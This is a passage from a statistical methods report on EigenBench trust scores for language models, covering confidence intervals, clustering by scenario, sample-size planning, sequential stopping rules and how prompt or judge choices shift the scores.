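The 1/√n rule holds only when there is enough data to estimate every rating reasonably well. When d = M, each judge has M − 1 rating differences and one tie parameter, for a total of M² free parameters. Five models therefore require 25 parameters, and 125 comparisons provide only five per parameter. A resample of 125 contains an average of only 79 distinct comparisons. In many resamples, some judges' ratings therefore become extreme, and the scores vary more than the rule predicts.

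This would make the line steeper at its left end and is the most likely reason for the September exponent. If the rule held exactly for large datasets, the intervals at n = 125 would have to be about 50% too long to account for the fitted decline. With 37 models the number of free quantities rises to 1,369, so the line can stay too steep until datasets are much larger. With a smaller d the problem ends at smaller datasets, because d = 2 needs only 185 free quantities. Negahban and colleagues prove an error bound that likewise applies only above a minimum number of comparisons per pair, which is higher when the strengths are very unequal or when few comparisons connect one part of the group with another.

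Ties have a more complicated effect. A tie between two equally rated models contains no information about which of them is better, so the error in their ratings grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − p), where p is the share of ties. However, the formula for T gives each model half of every tie, which makes the trust scores less sensitive to the ratings. For eight equally good models, the two effects combine as follows:

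| Share of ties | Interval length compared with no ties |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 33% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.38 |

A moderate share of ties therefore narrows the interval, and a very large share widens it. The wide intervals for deep ecology, which Chang and colleagues attribute to ties, would fit the lower part of the table. If the share of ties is the same at every dataset size, it moves the line up or down without changing the slope. It can still bend the left end of the line, because with 90% ties a dataset of 125 comparisons contains only about 12 clear preferences, too few to determine the ratings of five judges.

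The curve should bend visibly at its right end, but shared scenarios hide the bend. The 37-model run has 2,000 scenarios with an average of 70 comparisons each. Two subsets of 70,000 comparisons have none in common, but they draw on nearly the same scenarios. If those scenarios happen to favour Grok 4, they favour it in both subsets, so the difference between the subsets doesn't reveal the effect.

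For a plain average, the difference between the averages of two separate random subsets of s comparisons each has variance 2S²/s, where S² is the variance among all the comparisons in the pool. This holds however similar the verdicts within a scenario are, so the test would show a slope of −0.5 even if new comparisons on the same scenarios had almost stopped improving the score. A trust score isn't a plain average, but it behaves much like one when errors are small.

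The 12-point interval at 140,000 comparisons therefore assumes that verdicts are independent. With 70 verdicts per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 7.9 and the correct width about 35 points. The September intervals may also be too narrow if the bootstrap behind them resampled single comparisons, because such an interval shrinks with √n whether or not the verdicts are independent.

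### More comparisons on the same scenarios

Sampling error has two parts when several comparisons share a scenario:

variance = a/L + b/n

The variance of the trust score is a/L + b/n, where a is the variance between scenarios, b is the variance between verdicts within a scenario, L is the number of scenarios and n is the number of comparisons. If L and n grow together, both terms shrink and the interval follows the 1/√n rule. If only n grows, b/n approaches zero but a/L stays the same, so the interval eventually stops narrowing.

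In the earlier example of 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 scenarios, the intraclass correlation was 0.1 and the correct interval was 32 Elo points wide. As fractions of the variance of one verdict, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9.

| Scenarios | Comparisons per scenario | Total comparisons | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 32 points |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 28.5 points |
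| 1,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 28 points |
| 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 18 points |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same scenarios narrows the confidence interval by about a tenth, whereas spreading the original 30,000 comparisons over ten times as many scenarios narrows it by almost half.

ValueArena, for example, keeps L fixed. It uses the same scenarios in every run of a constitution so that all models get the same prompts, and further judgments increase only n. According to its documentation, the leaderboard's intervals are too narrow when there are few scenarios.

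Measurements on other benchmarks show how much the levelling-off can vary. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. Their problems correspond to the scenarios in this report, and their runs correspond to the comparisons. For the median model, unlimited runs on the same problems would narrow the interval from a single run by at most 14%. For the model whose results varied most between runs, they would narrow it by at most 23%.

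The gain is small because the runs mostly agree. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, and the median intraclass correlation was 0.74. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's answers less random, and they note that repetition could help more at higher temperatures. It could also help more in EigenBench if verdicts within a scenario are less alike. With a correlation of 0.1, going from one comparison per scenario to an unlimited number would shorten the interval by 68%. At nine comparisons per scenario, differences between scenarios and variation within them would each contribute about half of the variance, and the returns from adding more comparisons would diminish quickly.

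The reverse experiment keeps n constant and reduces L. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 school mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Every draw had the same mix of difficulty levels, but the number of templates varied from 10 to 100. The intervals in the table treat all 100 problems as independent.

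| Templates × variants | Actual standard deviation of the score | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The actual error more than tripled, but the average interval stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 percentage points wide. Its width depended almost entirely on the number of problems. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in the model's success rate, so a second variant of a template added little information.

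The effect is much weaker when tasks from the same source are less alike. Qiu also examined 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The intraclass correlation between tasks from one repository was only about 0.04. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories increased the median standard deviation by 25% compared with drawing 40 tasks at random, so the 40 concentrated tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

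The variance formula covers only errors that average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes the random parts of the error to items, prompt variants and repeated runs, and these parts shrink as a study collects more of each. The effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, shrink only if a study averages over several such choices. In EigenBench, increasing n or L would not change the effect of the judges' prompt.

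### A comparison with repeated runs

In *ReasonBENCH*, a study separate from EigenBench, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies on six tasks, with 30 runs for each combination they tested. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for prompting a model, such as having it write out its steps or search through several partial solutions. They computed bootstrap intervals from 3 to 30 runs and took their median length across combinations.

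The table compares their results with two predictions that start from the interval length at three runs. One is the plain 1/√n rule. The other accounts for the bootstrap's tendency to underestimate the standard error, by a factor of about √((n − 1)/n) for n runs, which shortens the interval by 18% at three runs but only 2% at 30.

| Runs | Strategies | Models | Plain 1/√n rule | With small-sample correction |
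|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5 points | about 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 2.28 points | 3.19 points | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 30 | 1.70 points | 1.85 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

Interval widths for the models closely follow the corrected rule. For the strategies, the median width falls faster than predicted up to 10 runs and more slowly afterwards. A median across combinations doesn't have to follow the same curve as each combination, and some strategies had intervals wider than 30 points with the fewest runs. An exponent fitted to the strategies between 10 and 30 runs would be −0.27, although the runs were ordinary repetitions of the same tests.

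The small-sample correction flattens the line at its left end, while the sparse data in EigenBench probably make it steeper. Opposing effects like these can partly cancel and leave an exponent close to −0.5.

Potatmitis and colleagues kept the questions fixed and repeated only the runs, so their intervals can shrink towards zero instead of levelling off at the a/L limit. These intervals show how precisely the study measured performance on those particular questions. Two of the six tasks have only 50 questions each. If a model always answered the same half of them correctly, every run would give the same score and the interval over runs would have zero width, but the 95% interval for performance on similar questions would be about 28 percentage points wide.

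### What a high R² proves

An R² of 0.96 or 0.99 on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, because almost any steadily falling curve reaches such a value over a wide enough range. R² compares the points' distance from the fitted line with the total variation in interval length. When n grows 256-fold, that total variation is so large that even a considerable bend in the curve barely lowers R².

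Suppose, for example, that the variance formula makes the squared length proportional to 1/n + 1/32,000. At 32,000 comparisons, half of the variance then comes from the scenarios and doesn't shrink as comparisons are added. A straight line through the nine sizes from 125 to 32,000, each double the last, still has an exponent of −0.45 and an R² of 0.995, a better fit than either of EigenBench's. But doubling the comparisons from 32,000 would shorten the interval by only 13%, instead of the 29% expected if the variance were proportional to 1/n alone, and even an unlimited number would shorten it by no more than 29%.

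A good fit doesn't identify the cause of the variation either. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no templates or other labelled sources. When draws took all the problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, the design-effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. The standard deviation grew because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and the extra variation disappeared when Qiu held the mix constant. Without that check, someone could have concluded from the fit that the problems shared sources.

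EigenBench's two fits indicate that, within the measured range, random differences between verdicts average out at about the expected rate, even after the fitted model and the eigenvector calculation. A numerical problem in either step could have kept the scores from converging. The fits give no evidence about the a/L part of the variance, which the subset test can't detect and a bootstrap of single comparisons leaves out.

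Plotting the interval's length multiplied by √n makes departures from the 1/√n rule easier to see, because the product is constant under that rule. In the invented example, the product would rise by 41% between 125 and 32,000 comparisons, while for the September fit it falls by about a third. If the fall occurs only in the smallest datasets, sparse data are enough to explain it and the rule holds for the rest, but the published exponent and constants don't show where it occurs.

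Detecting the scenario part requires splitting the data by scenario. In the 37-model run, an analyst could assign 1,000 different scenarios, with all their comparisons, to each of the two subsets, then compare the difference between these subsets with the difference between random subsets of the same size. If the verdicts within a scenario were independent, the two differences would be about equal. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the difference from the split by scenario would be almost three times as large.

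## How many comparisons to collect and when to stop

The number of comparisons a study needs depends on how its scores will be used. One reader may want to know a model's Elo score to within 10 points either way. Another who is choosing between two models may only need to know which scores higher. These aims call for different intervals and often very different amounts of data.

### Telling two models apart

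The data distinguish two models if the bootstrap interval for the difference between their Elo scores excludes zero. A common shortcut, similar to Arena's rule for ranks, is to check whether the models' individual intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), for example, advises evaluators not to declare a winner when the intervals overlap.

The shortcut is too strict. Two intervals that are each 20 points long stop overlapping only when the scores are 20 points apart. For that gap to arise by chance, one score has to be far too high while the other is far too low, which is less likely than either error alone. The gap that actually separates the models depends on how their errors are correlated:

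| Correlation between the two errors | Gap that separates the models |
|---|---|
| −1 | 20 points |
| −0.25 | 15.8 points |
| 0 | 14.1 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points |

Trust shares sum to 1, so their errors tend to be negatively correlated, with an average correlation of about −0.25 among five similar models. Errors can be positively correlated between models that answer alike, such as one language model under two similar personas. If the errors are uncorrelated, waiting for the intervals to separate takes twice as many comparisons as necessary. Hariri and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that two models are ranked correctly. By that formula, the probability is already 99.7% when two equally long 95% intervals just touch.

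The correct test still leaves many models tied. Zhou and colleagues compared all models on the same programming problems in each resample, but 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking remained unresolved at the 95% level.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a new version of a model has improved in accuracy, worsened or stayed the same within a set tolerance. An analyst of trust scores could likewise call two models equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lies between −10 and 10 Elo points. Without such a tolerance, a study of two equally good models has no clear stopping point.

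### Planning from a pilot

Suppose a pilot with five models collects 2,000 comparisons, 16 on each of 125 scenarios, and a bootstrap over scenarios gives an interval of 60 Elo points for the score of interest. The number of comparisons needed for a shorter interval is

n = pilot n × (pilot length / target length)^(1/α)

where α is the rate at which the interval shrinks. For a target of 20 points, the theoretical α of 0.5 gives 2,000 × 3² = 18,000 comparisons. The 0.528 from EigenBench's subset test gives about 16,000, but 0.5 is the safer choice for extrapolation.

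Sampling error in the pilot affects the required n more than the choice of exponent does. A standard error estimated from 125 scenarios is typically off by about 6%, and the required n depends on its square, so the true requirement could easily be anywhere from 13,800 to 22,800 comparisons.

The formula also assumes that the number of scenarios grows from 125 to 1,125 as the analyst adds comparisons. If the analyst kept the 125 scenarios and the intraclass correlation was 0.1, even unlimited comparisons would leave an interval of 48 points.

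Planning for a difference requires one more choice, the smallest gap worth detecting. If the interval for the difference is twice as long as the true gap, it excludes zero only about half the time, because the estimated gap is too small in half of all studies. For an 80% chance of separating the models, the interval can be at most 1.4 times as long as the gap. In the pilot, the interval for a difference would be about 85 points long if the two scores had equally long intervals and uncorrelated errors. The requirements are then:

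| True gap | Longest useful interval for the difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 56 points | 4,600 |
| 20 points | 28 points | 18,400 |
| 10 points | 14 points | 73,500 |
| 4 points | 5.6 points | 459,000 |

Separating two models that are 20 points apart takes about as much data as estimating one score with an interval 20 points long. Separating two models that are four points apart, like Kimi K2 and GPT 4.1 on universal kindness, takes 25 times as much. The errors in the two scores are usually correlated, so the analyst should compute the length of the interval for the difference directly from the pilot data.

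### From comparisons to model calls

Chang and colleagues call their data collection "quite inefficient" because one comparison takes up to five model calls: two answers, two reflections and a verdict. At five calls each, 18,000 comparisons require 90,000 calls. Having the judge rate all eight kindness criteria in one reply and reusing the same answers and reflections in several comparisons sharply reduces that number.

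The table shows three ways to collect data on a scenario. The last column assumes that any two verdicts on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1.

| Data collected per scenario | Comparisons | Calls | Calls for 18,000 comparisons | Calls for a 20-point interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on one pair | 1 | 5 | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| One pair in both orders, eight criteria | 16 | 6 | 6,750 | 6,750 |
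| Three answers, every pair in both orders, eight criteria | 48 | 12 | 4,500 | 10,300 |

Groups of three answers cost the least per comparison, but they don't reach a given precision at the lowest total cost, because they concentrate the verdicts on fewer scenarios. They become the better choice if the correlation between verdicts on different pairs is below about 0.04 while the correlation between verdicts on the same pair stays at 0.1. A pilot with groups of three can estimate both correlations.

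### New scenarios, more judges or repeated runs

An analyst with calls to spare can add scenarios, have more judges read the existing answers, or have the models answer the same scenarios again. Indeed gives a formula for the last option. With N inputs, k runs of each and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the length of the interval is proportional to

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (N k))

Extra runs, like extra comparisons on the same scenarios, can shorten the interval only so far, in this case to √ρ times its single-run length. On Indeed's mathematics questions, five runs shortened the interval by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, which has a high ρ, and by 54% for Qwen 3 8B, which has a low ρ. Indeed suggests starting with three or five runs, partly because they can be used to estimate ρ and decide whether more runs are worthwhile.

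Zhou and colleagues add prices to the calculation. If a new problem costs c_p and one run costs c_g, the best number of runs per problem is

R* = √((w / b) × (c_p / c_g))

where w is the variance between runs of the same problem and b is the variance between problems. With their estimate of 0.28 for w/b, R* rises above 1 when a new problem costs as much as 3.5 runs. Runs come in whole numbers, though, and two runs beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven. Five runs would be the best choice if a problem cost 88 times as much as a run. Precision changes little around the optimum. If problems actually cost ten times more than that, using five runs would lengthen the interval by 1.3%, and if they cost ten times less, by 9%.

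Indeed advises repeating runs, while Zhou and colleagues advise spending most of the budget on problems. These recommendations are compatible because they apply to different prices and correlations. In EigenBench, a new question from r/AskReddit costs almost nothing, and answering it takes no more calls than answering an old one again. Repeated runs are therefore useful mainly in a pilot, to measure how much the models' answers vary. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation, with an average error of about 0.1.

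Adding a second judge takes four calls per pair, compared with six for a new scenario, because the answers already exist. The four calls are two reflections and two verdicts, one of each for each reading order. A second judge is worthwhile only if the two judges' average verdicts on the same answers have a correlation below 0.2. If any two single verdicts on a pair have a correlation of 0.1, two averages of 16 verdicts each have a correlation of 0.64. In that case, the analyst gains more by giving each new scenario to one judge and rotating the judges so that each sees every pair equally often.

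Highly trusted judges have more influence on the scores, so in theory they should judge more scenarios. If all judges are equally noisy, the number of scenarios each one judges should be proportional to its trust share. For the five-model kindness ranking, this would shorten the intervals by only about 4%, which hardly justifies the complication.

Other methods use the results so far to choose the next call. Chang and colleagues suggest collecting more data where their fitted model predicts a judge's verdicts badly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested adaptive allocation with two judges that rated 100 answers for helpfulness. With one of the paper's two statistical models, adaptive allocation needed fewer calls and gave better-calibrated intervals than calling the judge on each answer in turn. The calls were simulated from the judges' score distributions,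 so the true result was known. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) chooses both the next pair of models and the next prompt to find the better model quickly instead of measuring its win rate accurately. Choosing scenarios this way for trust scores would change the mix of scenarios and therefore the true value that the score estimates.

### Stopping at a target width

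A pilot's forecast can be wrong, so it is natural to check the interval as data arrive and stop when it is short enough. Charles Stein worked out a two-stage version in 1945. The analyst collects a first sample, estimates the standard deviation s from it and calculates the total sample size as

N = (2 t s / target length)²

Here t replaces 1.96 and is slightly larger, to allow for the error in s. It is 1.98 for a first sample of 125 and 2.09 for a first sample of 20. The analyst then collects the remaining observations all at once. For the average of normally distributed data, the final interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true standard deviation. In the example above, the observations are the scenarios, and Stein's correction raises the total from 18,000 to about 18,400 comparisons.

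In 1965, Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analysed a fully sequential rule that re-estimates the standard deviation after every observation and stops once the interval reaches the target length. They proved that, as the target shrinks, coverage approaches 95% and the average sample size approaches the one that would be chosen if the true standard deviation were known.

Both rules work because the length of the interval depends on the spread of the data, not on which model is ahead. For normal data, the sample average and the sample standard deviation, s, are independent, so stopping when s is small doesn't bias the average. Either rule can still stop too early if s happens to be too small. In the extreme case, a small, unanimous sample gives a bootstrap interval of zero width, which meets any target. A minimum sample size largely prevents this.

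*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that stopping at a target precision suits language model evaluation, which often aims to describe how well a model performs rather than test a hypothesis. The paper uses Bayesian intervals, which mean the same thing under any stopping rule because they depend only on the data and the prior. It warns that the stopping decision can be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or if the model changes during the evaluation. The second problem could arise in EigenBench if a provider updates a model between the first and last batches.

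### Stopping when a difference looks significant

Stopping as soon as the interval for a difference excludes zero is much riskier. If two models are equally good, a single 95% interval excludes zero 5% of the time, and each further look increases the probability of a false positive. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that an analyst who tests after each of several equal batches has a 14% probability of at least one false positive with five looks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty.

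The same problem occurs on leaderboards with many models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models that answered 2,000 questions. They checked the ranking 200 times during each run, using standard methods that already correct for comparing many pairs. Depending on the test, 30% or 51% of runs contained at least one false statement about the ranks. With a single check planned in advance, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated checks caused the higher error rates.

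Early stopping also exaggerates the difference. In the pilot, a difference has to be about 42 points before its interval excludes zero. An analyst who stops there because one model seems to be ahead will publish a gap of at least 42 points, even if the true gap is four.

Bayesian intervals don't remove the risk of false positives from repeated checking. With a very flat prior and normal data, a 95% credible interval is almost the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval, so it excludes zero about as often when the models are equal and an analyst checks repeatedly.

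The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks and use a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% but makes each interval 23% wider. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential tests to model evaluation. According to the paper, some of these tests assume independent samples, while others relax this assumption but need more data. The paper also cautions that stopping points can vary between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce.

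### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the analyst check the results any number of times and stop at any point, for any reason, with an interval that still has at least 95% coverage. It consists of one interval for every sample size, constructed so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has 95% coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

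Many confidence sequences rest on an argument about betting. Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on each question, betting that model j will outscore model l. When the scores differ by Z, the gambler's wealth changes to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λZ)

If model j is no better than model l, the bets are fair or unfavourable. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The analyst can therefore check after every question and declare model j better once the wealth reaches 20. Suppose model j wins 60% of the questions on which the two models differ, and the gambler stakes 20% of the current wealth on each. The wealth then grows by about 2% per differing question and typically reaches 20 after about 150 such questions.

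To cover all ranks at once, Khosravi and Huo combine the bets on every pair of models. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, their method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. When they applied it to past results from 395 language models, identifying the top three on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, took 6.2% of the full evaluation because the method could drop most models early. Among the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the same task took 31%. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the true differences among those twenty, but on a smaller science benchmark, ARC-Challenge, it had settled none.

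*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, also concludes that sequential methods in general may need almost the full benchmark to compare close models.

The freedom to look at any time makes the interval longer. For an estimate that behaves like an average in large samples, a common confidence sequence replaces 1.96 with

√((1 + 1/x)(ln(1 + x) + 2 ln 20))

where x is proportional to the number of scenarios so far. The analyst chooses the constant of proportionality in advance, usually to make the interval as short as possible at the sample size where stopping is most likely. At that size, x is about 8. The cost is then:

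| Scenarios collected, relative to the planned number | Multiplier instead of 1.96 | Length compared with an ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.82 | 1.95 |
| One quarter | 3.25 | 1.66 |
| The planned number | 3.04 | 1.55 |
| Ten times | 3.25 | 1.66 |

An interval 1.55 times as wide needs 2.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same target width. In the example, a 20-point confidence sequence would need about 43,000 comparisons instead of 18,000. Deciding which model is better can take fewer extra comparisons, because a large difference lets the analyst stop early. At a planned look halfway through the benchmark, Khosravi and Huo's method found about as many differences as the strongest ordinary method, or more, on five of six benchmarks. At earlier planned looks, the ordinary methods found more.

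Applying these methods to EigenBench is not straightforward. Khosravi and Huo need a score for every model on every question and exclude pairwise comparisons, but they describe a method by Gu and colleagues (2026) that ranks models from such comparisons. It divides the permitted error among all ordered pairs of models. Five models form 20 ordered pairs, so the gambler's wealth must reach 400 instead of 20, which takes about twice as long. *CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's average error and uses cheap approximate scores to reduce the number of expensive judgments.

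The large-sample formula is the most natural fit for trust scores, with the standard error estimated by bootstrapping over scenarios. Its coverage would still need testing in simulations, as would that of the ordinary bootstrap interval.

### A procedure that re-estimates the number of runs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, used a rule similar to Stein's to decide how many times to run a benchmark to estimate a model's average score to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence. They started with 64 runs, calculated the standard deviation s of the scores and estimated the required number of runs as (1.645 s / 1)². If the estimate was above 64, they added the missing runs and recalculated, until they had completed enough runs.

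When the procedure was applied to four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on three benchmarks, the required number of runs ranged from 14 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, to 116 on AIME24, which has 30 mathematics problems. The common choice of 64 runs for every benchmark is therefore more than GPQA Diamond needs and too few for AIME24.

Zhu and colleagues checked each interval against the average of 64 separate runs. Three of the 12 averages fell outside their intervals, all on the AIME benchmarks. The researchers took this as further evidence that the right number of runs depends on the model and the benchmark. However, the 64-run averages also contain random error. Given the standard deviations implied by the required numbers of runs, we would expect about 2.4 of the 12 to fall outside even if the procedure worked perfectly.

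The size of the miss for the 32B model on AIME25 is harder to explain. The procedure gave 53.9%, while the comparison runs gave 56.6%, as did another 64 runs with the same settings as the comparison. Random variation alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large, which suggests that some condition differed between the procedure's runs and the others. No stopping rule can detect such a difference, because more runs under the same conditions only make the average more stable.

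The procedure also estimates performance on only 30 problems, because every run repeats the same ones. The margin of error for performance on similar problems could be as large as 18 percentage points, however many runs the procedure adds.

### A criterion that was impossible to fail

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, describes a stopping criterion that failed in a different way. Sarkar asked language models to extract the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, and repeated each request two to five times. To measure how many runs the average number of extracted items took to settle, Sarkar's criterion was the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed within a tolerance of the average over all runs.

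At the last run, the running average is the average over all runs, so the criterion compares a number with itself and is always met. In 48 of the 98 combinations of model and prompt, the average met the criterion only at the last run. Sarkar recommends treating these cases as not yet settled.

Another problem was that the documentation described the tolerance as relative, but the code used an absolute tolerance of 0.05 items. Of the 98 combinations, 50 settled before the last run with the absolute tolerance, and 80 did with a relative tolerance of 5%. Sarkar concluded that the study couldn't support any recommended number of runs.

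A milder form of the problem affects *ReliableEval*, in which Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many rewordings of a benchmark's prompts an evaluation needs. They run a reference model on 100 rewordings and look for the smallest n for which random subsets of n rewordings nearly always give results within 0.01 of those from all 100. A subset of all 100 passes automatically, and large subsets pass too easily because they contain most of the full set. With 80 rewordings, a subset's average typically differs from the average of all 100 by less than half as much as it differs from the true average. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only if n is much smaller than 100.

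A trust score can stop changing much before it is precise. Suppose an analyst has 18,000 comparisons and an interval 20 Elo points wide, then adds 2,000 comparisons from new scenarios. The score will typically move by only about 1.6 points, because 90% of the data are the same as before. An analyst who stops when the score "no longer changes" could mistake this small movement for a precision of one or two points. Comparing scores from subsets that share no scenarios avoids the overlap.

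### A stopping rule for trust scores

For most trust-score studies, stopping at a target width is the best choice. The example of five models and a target of 20 Elo points leads to the following rule, which the analyst should write down before collecting the main data:

1. **Pilot.** Collect 2,000 comparisons from 125 scenarios, with one pair of answers and one judge per scenario. For larger groups, use at least five judged pairs for each free parameter of the fitted model, which means 320 scenarios for eight models with d = M. This number is a rule of thumb, meant to keep sparse data from distorting the forecast.
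2. **Target.** Require every model's 95% interval, from a bootstrap over whole scenarios, to be at most 20 points long. Plan n from the longest interval in the pilot. If it is 60 points, the plan is 18,000 comparisons.
3. **Minimum n.** Don't check the stopping condition before 14,000 comparisons, which is about the lower end of the range that the pilot supports.
4. **Batch size.** Add 2,000 comparisons at a time, always from 125 new scenarios, and check the intervals after each batch. A batch takes 750 model calls.
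5. **Cap.** Stop at 28,000 comparisons, or 10,500 calls, even if an interval is still too long, and publish the length it has reached.

The analyst should compute the intervals for differences between models only once, after collection has ended, and correct for the number of pairs. Stopping early for a clear difference requires planning either a fixed number of interim analyses with a stricter threshold or a confidence sequence. If collection reaches the cap and a pair's interval includes zero but extends beyond the equivalence tolerance, the pair remains undecided. A pair with a true gap of four points will probably remain undecided, since detecting that gap reliably would take about 172,000 calls.

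## What the interval leaves out and how to check it

A study can follow this stopping rule and reach a 20-point interval for every model, yet its scores can still move by 90 points when someone repeats the work with different questions. The interval reflects sampling error, which shrinks as the study adds scenarios, but not the effect of choices that stay the same in every resample, such as the source of the scenarios, the wording of the constitution and the group of judges.

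### How far scores move when the setup changes

Chang and colleagues ranked the same five models on universal kindness with scenarios from r/AskReddit, AIRiskDilemmas and the Open Assistant dataset. The Open Assistant scenarios were opening messages that volunteers had written to language models, such as "Is free will an illusion?"

| Model | r/AskReddit | AIRiskDilemmas | Open Assistant | Range |
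|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1543 | 1568 | 25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1538 | 1460 | 78 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | 1433 | 1403 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1493 | 1559 | 91 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1468 | 1448 | 49 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with all three sources. GPT 4.1 is third on r/AskReddit and last on the other two, while Grok 4 ranges from fourth place to within nine points of first. Based on the September fit, intervals from 24,000 comparisons, the size of the original five-model run, are about 9 to 10 Elo points long. Even if dependence within scenarios makes the correct intervals three times as long, two independent runs with the same source would differ by more than about 22 points only 5% of the time, so sampling error can't explain a range of 75 or 91 points.

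Adding models to the group has a smaller effect. Chang and colleagues started with four models and added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both. Each time, they rescaled the original four models' shares to sum to 1 so that the scores stayed comparable. When they added both models, Grok 4's score fell from 1501 to 1478 and GPT 4.1's rose from 1482 to 1487, which reversed their order. The other two original models' scores moved by 10 points or less.

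Adding Claude 4 Sonnet alone lowered Grok 4's score by 15 points. Claude 4 Sonnet held about 23% of the trust in that five-model group, so by a rough calculation it gave Grok 4 a third less trust than the original four judges did. The full 23-point drop is only weak evidence of a real shift if the correct intervals are about 30 points wide and the errors in the two runs are independent. Runs that share verdicts have positively correlated errors, which would make the drop stronger evidence.

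Rewording the constitution gave each model's score a standard deviation of at most 16 Elo points. A 30-point bootstrap interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8, so for the most affected model, most of the variation came from the wording. Two wordings could put that model's scores 40 points apart.

The system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the scenario, matters even more. In the experiment with five language models under five personas, the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in trust scores and the language model for 21%. Even without a persona, the system prompt in EigenBench includes instructions for the answering models to respond in character and not to mention being an AI. A different instruction might produce different scores, and resampling would not reveal that difference.

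Small details of a prompt can also change a score. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the task instruction away from the text that a model had to classify. On two benchmarks with short texts, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points for all five models in their main comparison. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 75% to 28% on news topics, with a 95% interval of 42 to 52 points for the difference. A conventional interval around either accuracy would have been only about 8 points wide. The same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the tasks had right answers, so the figures don't carry over to EigenBench.

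### Errors and changes in the quantity measured

The true value of a trust score depends on where the scenarios come from, so Grok 4's scores of 1468 and 1559 estimate different quantities and can both be correct. The difference leads to an error only if someone reads the r/AskReddit score as a measure of how kind Grok 4 is in all conversations. Adding Claude 4 Sonnet to the judges likewise changes whose opinion the score summarises.

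People who rephrase a criterion without meaning to change it expect the same scores. Variation between wordings is therefore an error in any claim about kindness, though not in a claim about one particular wording. To make the broader claim, an analyst can write several versions of the criterion and treat them as a sample. With a standard deviation of 16 points across wordings, an interval for the score under a new wording would be about 63 points wide.

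The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the guidance by Keller and colleagues on these two quantities, gives an example from a science benchmark. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not across the wider population of similar questions. NIST leaves the choice to evaluators and asks them to state which quantity they use.

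Bias is any consistent gap between the quantity the score should measure and the value the pipeline converges to as the dataset grows. If an interval is 20 points wide and the scores are biased by 10 points, the interval covers the intended value about 50% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the interval's width but leave the bias unchanged, so coverage would fall to about 2.5%.

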